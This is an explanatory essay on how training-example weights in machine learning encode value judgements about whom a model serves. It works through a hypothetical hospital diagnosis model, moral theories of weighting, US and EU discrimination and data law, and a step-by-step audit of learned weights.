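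Finding v is hard. If the hospital asked patients how much a correct diagnosis was worth to them, they would have a reason to exaggerate, because higher answers would make the model more accurate for people like them. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that ordinary cost-sensitive learning neglects this problem.

Equal welfare weights can also fail to settle a choice. The hospital's two equally accurate models miss the same number of ill people, but the second misses fewer in group B and more in group A. If every missed illness does the same harm, a planner with equal weights has no preference between them. If either group gets extra weight, the planner prefers the model that misses fewer ill people in that group. A hospital that has never discussed its weights will use whichever model training happens to produce.

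Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge critics' objections that welfare economics makes subjective judgements and requires comparing one person's benefit with another's. The second objection matters here because only the product of a person's welfare weight w and benefit u affects welfare. Doubling someone's benefit and halving their weight leaves welfare unchanged, so the weights mean little until someone has measured the benefits.

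### Working backwards from decisions

If nobody has stated the welfare weights, it may be possible to infer them from the decisions. Hu and Chen start with a good that a planner can divide as finely as they like, such as nurses' time. Suppose another minute would be worth 2 units of benefit to one patient, 1 to a second and 0.5 to a third. If the planner thinks the current division is the best possible, moving a little time from one patient to another can't improve it. Each patient's welfare weight, multiplied by their gain from a little more time, must therefore equal the same number k:

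$$w_i\,m_i = k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_i = \frac{k}{m_i}$$

With gains m of 2, 1 and 0.5, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 1 to 2, or 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 when scaled to add up to 1. The planner won't move any of the third patient's time to the others, even though they would gain more from another minute, so the planner must value the third patient's benefit most.

A classifier's decisions are usually all-or-nothing. Hu and Chen's proof fails in this case, even if one uses the gain from a positive decision instead of the gain from a little more of the good, which they state is enough for it to hold. Suppose the hospital has a single specialist appointment, worth 2, 1 and 0.5 to the same three patients. These values don't depend on who gets the appointment, so the formula gives weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 whoever is chosen. With those weights, the planner would be indifferent between the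 three patients, so the weights can't explain why one was chosen over the others.

What one can infer is that the recipient's weight times gain is at least as large as anyone else's. That leaves a range of possible weights:

| Who gets the appointment | Lowest possible weight for that patient | Do equal weights fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient who gains 2 | 1/7 | Yes |
| The patient who gains 1 | 2/7 | No |
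| The patient who gains 0.5 | 4/7 | No |

A planner who gives the appointment to the patient who gains most could be using any of a very wide range of weights. Giving it to the patient who gains least reveals more about the weights, because the planner must then value that patient's benefit at least four times as much as that of the patient who gains most, and at least twice as much as the remaining patient's.

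Björkegren and colleagues estimate the weights from inequalities of this kind by adding an assumption about random errors in the ranking. They studied PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, using data on how much it improved different households' consumption, health and schooling. The programme was more likely to include indigenous households, but these households benefited so much more than others that the choices were consistent with valuing them 11.7% less. The choices also implied a weight 5.7% higher for each additional person in a household. The estimated values were similar to those Mexican residents expressed in a 2021 survey.

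The same thing could happen at the hospital. The weights chosen earlier to equalise miss rates were 1.4 for ill patients in group B and 0.85 for those in group A, a ratio of about 1.65. If a missed illness does twice as much harm in B, equal concern for everyone would require a ratio of 2. The hospital would then be valuing a benefit in B at about 82% of the same benefit in A, even though its weights seem to favour B.

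To find out, it would need to know how much patients of each kind gain from a diagnosis. Björkegren and colleagues' method requires an experiment to measure this, and someone has to choose which outcomes to include. Leaving one out amounts to assuming it has no value.

### Stricter fairness that helps nobody

Hu and Chen also studied how tightening a fairness rule affects people. They used a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, and limited how strongly group membership could be related to a person's distance from the boundary. They measured each group's welfare as the share of its members who received a positive decision, such as a loan.

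As Hu and Chen tightened the limit, the classifier's loss rose steadily, but its decisions changed only at certain points. Between those points, the classifier became "fairer" by the chosen measure while everyone's decision stayed the same. At some of these points, someone lost a positive decision and nobody gained one. On census data, they found stricter settings that were worse for the groups than looser ones. Always preferring the stricter setting therefore violates the Pareto principle, which favours an option that is better for some people and worse for none. Baumann likewise identifies fairness constraints that leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

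The result shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often. It also depends on treating every positive decision as a benefit. In one of the two cases that Hu and Chen describe, the person who loses a positive decision had received it by mistake. Someone who can't repay a loan, for example, may be better off without it.

Still, the hospital has a reason to state welfare weights and not just a limit on the gap between groups. If everyone's weight is above zero, a weighted sum of benefits cannot favour a model that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

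### Who should count more

Different moral theories imply different weights. Suppose the hospital can choose between four models that raise the same false alarms, and that every missed illness does equal harm.

| Model | Ill people found in A, of 800 | Ill people found in B, of 300 | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 600 (75%) | 150 (50%) | 750 |
| Small shift | 560 (70%) | 186 (62%) | 746 |
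| Large shift | 512 (64%) | 192 (64%) | 704 |
| Levelled down | 400 (50%) | 150 (50%) | 550 |

Utilitarians choose the current model because it finds the most people. They argue that an illness is equally bad whoever has it, so the hospital shouldn't leave four more people undiagnosed to change which group the undiagnosed come from. They give everyone's welfare the same weight, although training weights may differ if errors do unequal harm. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, objects that over-represented groups can dominate an average. In the hospital, a gain of one percentage point for group A offsets a loss of up to 2.67 points for group B. A utilitarian would answer that one point represents eight people in group A but only three in group B.

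Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They don't object to inequality in itself, so they have no reason to harm group A unless this helps someone worse off. The geometric mean of everyone's benefits, which Rosenfeld and Xu list as Nash welfare, is one formula that works this way. If a person's benefit is their chance of being found when ill, the weight on a small improvement is inversely proportional to that chance. An ill person in B would have 1.5 times the weight of one in A under the current model, and 1.13 times after the small shift. The geometric mean is highest for the small shift, at 67.7%, against 67.1% for the current model and 64% for the large shift.

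A steeper formula would give group B more, and prioritarians have no agreed way to decide how steep it should be. They also care about how well a person's life is going overall, which the chance of a diagnosis doesn't measure well, so a poor patient in group A may have a stronger claim than a rich one in group B.

Maximin judges each model by how well it serves the worst-off. Diaz traces it to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who didn't know which position they would occupy would choose the arrangement with the best worst outcome. It appeals because nobody has to accept a worse position so that people who are already better off can gain more. In Hu and Chen's description, the worst-off person gets a weight of 1 and everyone else gets 0. In the hospital, maximin favours the large shift, which finds 6 more ill people in B than the small shift but 48 fewer in A, which is a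 large net loss. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,100 ill patients would have a 68% chance of being found under the current model and 64% under the large shift.

Maximin also ranks the current model and the levelled-down one equally, because both miss half of the ill people in group B. Such ties are common. Diaz reports that 83% of the entries in one search-engine competition tied when judged by their worst result. Diaz recommends leximin, which breaks a tie by comparing the next-worst-off people, and so ranks the current model higher. Penalising inequality directly is riskier. Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of subtracting λ times the variance of people's benefits from the average benefit. With λ above about 14.7, the hospital would prefer the levelled-down model to the current one, although nobody would be better off.

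For people who see extra weight as compensation, it matters how the groups came to differ. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, discusses the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's point that many statistics result from how people choose to act, so a policy can't simply take them as given. If the model is worse for group B because the hospital neglected those patients for decades and kept poor records, the hospital is partly responsible and owes them more than a stranger would. The weight should then depend on the wrong and its remaining effects, whatever the group's size, and should fall as the hospital puts things right. But a group weight is an imprecise way to compensate people. It also favours a patient in group B who moved to the area last month, and it disadvantages patients in group A who neglected nobody.

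Luck egalitarians make a related distinction between bad luck, which they think society should make up for, and the results of people's own choices. Binns notes that training data rarely contain the information needed to judge responsibility. The distinction is also disputed. For example, someone who gave up paid work to care for a relative chose to do so, but may still deserve help.

Relational egalitarians think that the point of equality is for people to relate to each other as equals, and that sharing benefits equally is only part of this. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) applies this idea to machine learning, drawing on the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Iris Marion Young. One inequality Anderson describes is a hierarchy of standing, in which institutions routinely give "special weight" to the interests of some groups and neglect those of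 others. On this view, a weight of 0.73 for ill patients in group B is much worse if the hospital has long neglected the same people in its appointments, staffing and research than if it is an isolated case.

This view doesn't produce a number, but it explains harms that the other theories can miss. Kong gives the example of image classifiers that mistook South Asian wedding clothes for chain mail. Weighting such photographs more heavily might reduce the errors, but part of the harm is that the classifiers treated Western weddings as normal and others as strange. Another of Anderson's hierarchies is domination, in which people are subject to an authority that isn't accountable to them. Patients in group B could therefore object even to a generous weight if they had no way to challenge it.

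The right answer may also depend on the setting. Binns suggests that equal opportunity may suit job interviews, while airport security might have to search every group equally often, even if base rates differ, so that no group feels singled out.

### Objections to the argument

There is a lot of truth in the objection that a training weight is a technical setting, unrelated to anyone's worth. Of the four schemes compared earlier, the one that gave ill patients in group B the largest weight also flagged people in A at a lower level of risk than people in B. Moturu and colleagues stress that LiLAW's weights don't use class frequencies or protected characteristics such as race, so a small group gets more weight only if its members are hard to classify.

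Autor and colleagues point out that a single weight per person is also too crude to express many judgements. Misdiagnosing a heart attack as indigestion may be much worse than misdiagnosing it as angina, but a larger weight on the record raises the penalty for both mistakes. They would rather start from stated preferences about each kind of mistake.

So a list of weights isn't a ranking of people, but the argument only requires that changing the weights can change whom the model misses. For 55 ill people in group B and 55 in group A, being missed depends on which of the two equally accurate models the hospital uses, so they have a stake in the weights whatever the engineer meant by them.

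A better reply is that someone has already stated the value by choosing a metric. *Metric-Optimized Example Weights* (2018) describes a method that learns weights to maximize the trained model's performance on a metric its designer has chosen. If the hospital chooses equal miss rates, the weights are only a means to that end, and people who disagree can argue about the metric. This answers much of the concern when the designer chose the metric for moral reasons. It is less convincing when the metric is average accuracy on whatever reference set was convenient, since a different reference set can produce different weights. A goal for groups also leaves open much of how to weight the people within them. Chai and Wang aim for balance between groups, but their method also gives more weight to the people in each group whom the model gets wrong.

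The result can also differ from the stated goal. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (Souverain and Égré, 2024) presents FairDream, a tool that lets people without technical training correct a model by reweighting. One test aimed to narrow the gap between two age groups in the share of people predicted to earn more than $50,000. In the corrected model, errors on the younger group counted eight times as much as errors on the older one.

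| | Aged 17–29, before | Aged 29–37, before | Aged 17–29, after | Aged 29–37, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to earn over $50,000 | 12% | 66% | 16% | 59% |
| True positive rate | 68% | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 20% | 3% | 4% |

The stated goal was demographic parity, but the outcome was much closer to equalised odds. Souverain and Égré explain that the weights raise the penalty for disagreeing with the recorded label, which pushes the model to be right about young people but not to predict high incomes for more of them. They consider this outcome fairer when labels record facts such as income, but accept that users could easily misinterpret it.

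The figures need caution because they imply that 65% of the older group earned over $50,000, while the paper elsewhere gives 24%. In a broader comparison of 16 corrections, the gap in true positive rates was larger with the method of Agarwal and colleagues in ten cases and with FairDream in six, a fairly small difference.

Another objection is that a larger weight doesn't guarantee more influence. The effect of weights can fade in large networks. Even in a smaller model, multiplying the weight of everyone in group B by 4 may do nothing, because it raises the penalty for false alarms there as much as the penalty for misses. This is a good reason not to treat a file of weights as a record of whom the hospital values, and it also means the hospital can't show that it has given group B priority just by pointing to the file.

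Priority has a clearer effect when the hospital allocates something scarce. Suppose it has too few follow-up appointments and offers them in order of each patient's risk multiplied by a welfare weight. If the weight is 4 for group B and 1 for group A, a patient in B with a 10% risk ranks level with a patient in A with a 40% risk. The hospital can rank patients this way using well-calibrated probabilities from an unweighted model, and everyone can see how much priority it is giving.

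Sceptics may also doubt that weights set by hand are more legitimate than learned ones. People can be prejudiced or careless, and many accept a default. Binns discusses the view that discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's contempt or ill will. An algorithm has neither, so on this view learned weights might be better than those set by a biased official.

Written formulas can contain strange judgements too. A person's weight in FairDream depends on how far their group trails the best-treated one and is proportional to the group's share of the population. If two groups trail by the same amount and make up 20% and 5% of the population, each member of the larger group gets four times the weight. Souverain and Égré want the weights to reflect how many people are at a disadvantage, but a larger group already has more records, so the formula in effect counts its size twice.

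So a weight isn't legitimate just because a person wrote it. But because FairDream's formula is written down, a reader can find this problem and object to it. That is harder with thousands of learned weights that change at every step, unless someone has stated what they are for. Hand-set weights can also be hard to follow. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey that shares its title with Binns's essay, warns that reweighing subtly changes the make-up of the data, which makes the process less transparent.

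Learned weights can differ between similar people without doing harm, even though this seems to violate the principle of treating like cases alike. Suppose two ill patients in group B have identical records, and a method gives one a weight of 1 and the other 0.2. If those weights stay fixed, training on all the data gives the same model as if both had a weight of 0.6, because training only adds up their weighted losses. Future patients with the same record will also get the same prediction as each other. The two patients might still reasonably want an explanation for the difference.

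Giving some patients less weight becomes a problem when it follows a pattern. If every patient in group B who also has diabetes gets a weight of 0.2, the model may become less accurate for future patients like them. The hospital could still owe those patients a reason for the lower weight, even if the model's miss rates are equal for the two groups.

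## Who may set the weights, and how they can be checked

To give ill patients in group B a larger weight, the hospital has to know who is in group B. If A and B are racial groups, or men and women, the law may limit both collecting that information and using it in training.

### Race and sex in training under American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex) from disparate impact (unjustified harm to one group from a neutral rule). If the hospital uses race to set the training weights but the model never receives race as an input, two new patients with the same test results get the same prediction, whatever their race. Legal scholars disagree about whether using race only in training is disparate treatment.

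Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that using race only in training doesn't by itself make a method lawful, though some scholars would allow any such method. An employer who used race in training to find proxies for it, and then built a model to exclude Black applicants, would plainly break the law. But Kim considers oversampling an under-represented group lawful, because it neither uses race to decide a particular case nor mechanically favours one group. Methods that aim for fixed proportions of each group are legally much riskier.

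Reweighing is hard to classify legally. Kim cites Kamiran and Calders's paper as an example of both oversampling, which should raise no legal concern, and training-only methods, whose status depends on the details. Their formula makes the weighted illness rate the same in both groups, so a court might see it as an attempt to produce proportional outcomes. Weights that reduce missed diagnoses in group B seem easier to defend.

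Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, are more pessimistic. They expect courts to treat most fairness methods as affirmative action, and point to a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a university's practice of giving minority applicants 20 extra points out of 150. They think using race only in training looks safer, but warn that it can amount to disparate treatment in practice. It can also give a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than using race openly, which makes it harder to justify. They find one precedent encouraging because the Court, when it ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion test, did not fault the test's designer for oversampling minorities while researching the jobs.

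The two sides also disagree about how to show that a weight harmed someone. Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), as Kim describes it, tests for harm by removing the fairness constraint and checking whether the person's result changes. The hospital's second model missed 55 more ill people in group A than the first, so many of them could use this test to argue that the weights harmed them. Kim replies that no single correct model exists for comparison, since another random seed or sample of records might also have changed their results. This reply answers one patient's claim better than a claim by the whole group. If the hospital trained each version many times and the average number of missed patients in group A rose from 200 to 255, chance would not explain the increase.

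These articles came out before 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) presents the ruling as limited to racial classifications in individual decisions, and notes that the constitutional clause behind it doesn't apply directly to private companies. But it acknowledges that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test for variables that stand in for race.

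In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that requiring companies to prevent unintended disparate impact violates the Constitution. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the department's claim that the law in effect makes developers use race and sex "when building and using" a model. That reasoning would cover example weights, but it is a party's argument, not a ruling. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that by May a federal court had paused enforcement and that a replacement bill would remove the law's mandatory bias audits.

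So a hospital or employer can't be sure that weighting by race or sex is lawful, even if the finished model uses neither as an input. Its reasons for the weighting will matter. Kim expects a model to be easier to defend if its designers can explain each choice by a fairness concern, such as unreliable data. Ho and Xiang look to cases on government contracts, where courts have allowed explicit racial preferences that remedy an institution's own past discrimination. Under that approach, the hospital would have to show how much its own neglect had harmed group B and set the weight accordingly. It would struggle to justify a weight that made up for harm done by others.

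### What a lender may ask

An American lender usually can't weight by race or sex because it doesn't have the data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The section is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It makes exceptions for required reports on mortgages and small-business loans, and for voluntary self-tests. A lender running a self-test must tell applicants that they needn't answer and that the purpose is to monitor compliance. The answers would let the lender check a model's errors by group, but it probably couldn't use them to set training weights.

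Lenders now also have less reason to check. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect in July, states that the Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has never decided that question, but it has allowed such claims under the housing and employment laws, so a mortgage lender could still face one. According to the bureau's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule also stops lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. A separate rule from May removes detailed racial and ethnic categories from small-business loan data, which will make it harder to spot errors that affect one small group.

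### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

European law more openly allows developers to collect such data. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and moved its content to a new Article 4a. The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. It allows these added groups to look for bias but doesn't require them to.

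The permission covers "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age aren't among them, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to those. An organisation may use special-category data only where strictly necessary, and must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- Technical measures restrict reuse and protect privacy.
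- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The conditions on deletion and access make weights harder to audit. If the hospital deletes everyone's group after training, nobody can check the weights by group, so the hospital should run that check before the deletion and keep the resulting counts. An outside auditor may have to work from those counts too. The weights can also reveal the deleted data. Under reweighing, only ill patients in group B have a weight of 0.73, so anyone with the file of weights could identify them. The hospital would have to delete or protect that file as well.

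Article 10(2) of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for systems on the Act's main list, which includes hiring and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.

A weight may be unlawful under discrimination law even when processing the data is permitted. EU law allows "positive action" to make up for disadvantage, but the EU's Court of Justice has strictly limited quotas, as *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) describes. In one case, an employer chose a woman over an equally qualified man because women were under-represented. The Court ruled against the employer because the preference was automatic. It later accepted a similar policy that let an individual man's circumstances outweigh the preference. A weight on training examples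 has no such exception, so courts would probably reject it if they treated it as a quota.

Weerts and colleagues argue that courts often shouldn't treat fairness corrections this way. Correcting mismeasured data, or a model that works worse for one group, may be how an organisation avoids discriminating. They cite the Dutch dating app Breeze, which asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute replied that this wasn't preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act.

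On this view, the hospital's reason for a weight could decide its legal status. If weights of 1.4 and 0.85 bring the groups' miss rates together, they correct a difference in how well the model works for each group. Raising group B's weight further to compensate for past neglect looks more like positive action.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

Adversarially reweighted learning and similar methods need no group labels, so they avoid most of these problems. But without labels, it is hard to find out whose data got more weight. A hospital that had never recorded ethnicity could see that 300 patients had weights near zero, but not that most of them were from one ethnic group.

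The hospital could ask a random sample of patients for their group and use the answers only to check the model. A sample of 1,000 would be too small, because it would include only about 80 ill people from group A and 30 from group B. If the true miss rates were 25% and 50%, the measured gap could easily be anywhere from 5 to 45 points. Patients who decline to answer may also differ from those who agree. The hospital would do better to ask patients it already knows are ill, since the miss rate is calculated only from them.

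### Letting the affected people decide

WeBuildAI, a project that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, let people affected by an algorithm design it. The algorithm chose which organisation should receive each donation of surplus food from a charity in Pittsburgh. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how long ago they had last received a donation. The researchers used each person's answers to build a model of their views. For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and a points system combined the rankings.

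Participants generally wanted to balance need against travel time, but disagreed about how much each should count. They also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the staff the largest share, a little under half. In a test on past donations, the resulting algorithm sent food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making the drives longer.

A hospital could use the same approach by asking patients to choose between outcomes. For example, it could ask whether they would accept finding 40 fewer ill people in group A in order to find 36 more in group B. It shouldn't ask them to choose example weights, because even engineers find the effects of those hard to predict. The engineers would then look for weights or thresholds that produced the outcome patients preferred. The hospital would also have to decide how to count the votes. If every patient has one vote, group B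 has 20% of the votes, but if each group has half the votes, each person in B counts four times as much as each person in A.

Another approach is to learn a social welfare function, a formula for combining everyone's benefits, from decisions that people have already made. Pardeshi and colleagues studied this in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), using a family of formulas called power means. For the hospital, if a and b are the shares of ill people found in groups A and B, the formula is

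$$W_p = \left(\frac{800\,a^p + 300\,b^p}{1{,}100}\right)^{1/p}$$

A p of 1 gives the ordinary average. Lower values give more priority to the worse-served group, and as p falls without limit the formula approaches maximin. Pardeshi and colleagues proved that a manageable number of comparisons between outcomes is enough to learn such a formula, even if some judgements are inconsistent.

But one decision may reveal very little, as in the earlier choice between three options. The current model finds 75% of ill people in group A and 50% in group B, the small shift finds 70% and 62%, and the large shift finds 64% in both.

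| Model chosen | What it implies about p |
|---|---|
| Current | Above about 0.6 |
| Small shift | Between about −40 and 0.6 |
| Large shift | Below about −40 |

A committee that chose the small shift could hold almost any view between mild concern for the worse-off and near-maximin. To narrow this down, the hospital would need to give the committee closer choices.

Learning from old decisions also assumes that they were good. If the hospital neglected group B for decades, a formula that fits its decisions well may repeat the neglect. This formula also can't compensate group B for past neglect, because it gives priority to whichever group is worse served, whatever the cause. The results are more useful as a description for the committee to discuss than as a rule to apply automatically.

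### Auditing the hospital's weights

Suppose the hospital has trained a model with weights learned from a reference set, and an auditor wants to know whom they favoured. Using the weights that the engineers logged during training, the auditor averages each patient's weight over the whole run, scales them so that the overall average is 1, and sorts the patients by cell. These figures are invented:

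| | Records | Average weight | Share of total weight | Weights below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group A | 800 | 3.00 | 24% | 40 (5%) |
| Healthy, group A | 7,200 | 0.75 | 54% | 720 (10%) |
| Ill, group B | 300 | 2.00 | 6% | 75 (25%) |
| Healthy, group B | 1,700 | 0.94 | 16% | 170 (10%) |

An ill patient counts 4 times as much as a healthy one in group A, but only 2.1 times as much in group B. By the odds rule, a flexible model given each patient's group would flag people in A once their risk reaches about 20%, and people in B once it reaches about 32%. A check by group alone would not reveal this difference, because group B has 20% of the records and 22% of the weight.

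The last column also shows that a quarter of the ill patients in group B counted for almost nothing in training. Doctors should reread those 75 patients' charts to see how many of the diagnoses are wrong. If 60 are right, the auditor should find out what those 60 patients have in common.

The auditor then repeats the training with other random seeds. If each of five runs gave near-zero weights to a new random quarter of these 300 patients, probably no patient would be in all five quarters. If the same 50 people had near-zero weights every time, chance couldn't explain it. Next, the auditor changes the reference set. If a set with equal numbers from both groups cuts the number of patients with near-zero weights from 75 to 20, the original choice of reference patients excluded most of the 75, and whoever made that choice should have to defend it.

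Weights don't always affect the finished model, so the auditor also measures their influence by training several models with the learned weights and several without, then comparing how many ill people in each patient group the two sets of models miss. To test the effect of the 75 exclusions, the auditor can give those patients the average weight of the other ill patients in group B and retrain.

The final step is to count errors on new patients. The auditor should compare the weighted and unweighted models at the same 50% threshold, then lower the unweighted model's threshold until it produces as many false alarms as the weighted model and compare them again. The second comparison is needed because learned weights often just make a model flag more people. The table gives invented results for 10,000 new patients with the same mix as the original records.

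| | No weights, 50% threshold | No weights, lower threshold | Learned weights, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people missed in A, of 800 | 200 | 130 | 120 |
| Ill people missed in B, of 300 | 150 | 105 | 129 |
| Healthy people flagged in A | 360 | 560 | 576 |
| Healthy people flagged in B | 85 | 152 | 136 |

The model with learned weights detects 80 more ill people in group A and 21 more in group B than the model in the first column, but it also raises 267 more false alarms. The unweighted model with a lower threshold raises as many false alarms as the weighted model, but detects 24 more ill people in B and only 10 fewer in A. The hospital would be better off without these weights unless it has a reason to favour group A.

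The auditor should also report how many people each change affects. A net loss of 24 in group B could mean that the weighted model misses 40 people whom the other model would have found, and finds 16 whom the other would have missed. Chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about 7 or 8 among those 56 people (√56 ≈ 7.5), so a difference of 24 is probably real. The hospital could then read the charts of the 40 people to learn what kind of patient the weighted model newly misses.

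### What documentation and toolkits already record

Existing documentation covers parts of this audit. Datasheets, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, describe where a data set came from, who is in it and how it was cleaned. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, report a model's performance by group. Neither has a standard place to record the weights given to training examples. A model card could include the last column of the error table, but a reader would learn nothing about the 75 patients whom training ignored.

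Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to explain what the system is designed to optimise and any trade-offs its developers made. This should cover the choice of a fairness target or a reference set, although the annex doesn't specifically mention example weights. Regulation 2026/1744 lets small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, provide this information in a simplified form.

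Software toolkits record some of the information needed to check the weights. AI Fairness 360, which IBM released in 2018, includes Kamiran and Calders's reweighing and stores the resulting weight with each record, so an auditor could quickly tabulate the weights by cell. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, includes Agarwal and colleagues' method and can report error rates by group. It keeps the multipliers needed to recalculate the example weights, but its "weights" are the shares given to the different models in the final mixture, which an auditor could mistake for example weights.

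Neither toolkit can record why the hospital chose its target. The hospital could add a page to the model card naming who approved the target and the reference set, with their reasons and the tables of weights and errors. It should also set a date for repeating the audit, because a weight that corrects for too few records from group B should shrink as the hospital collects more of them.
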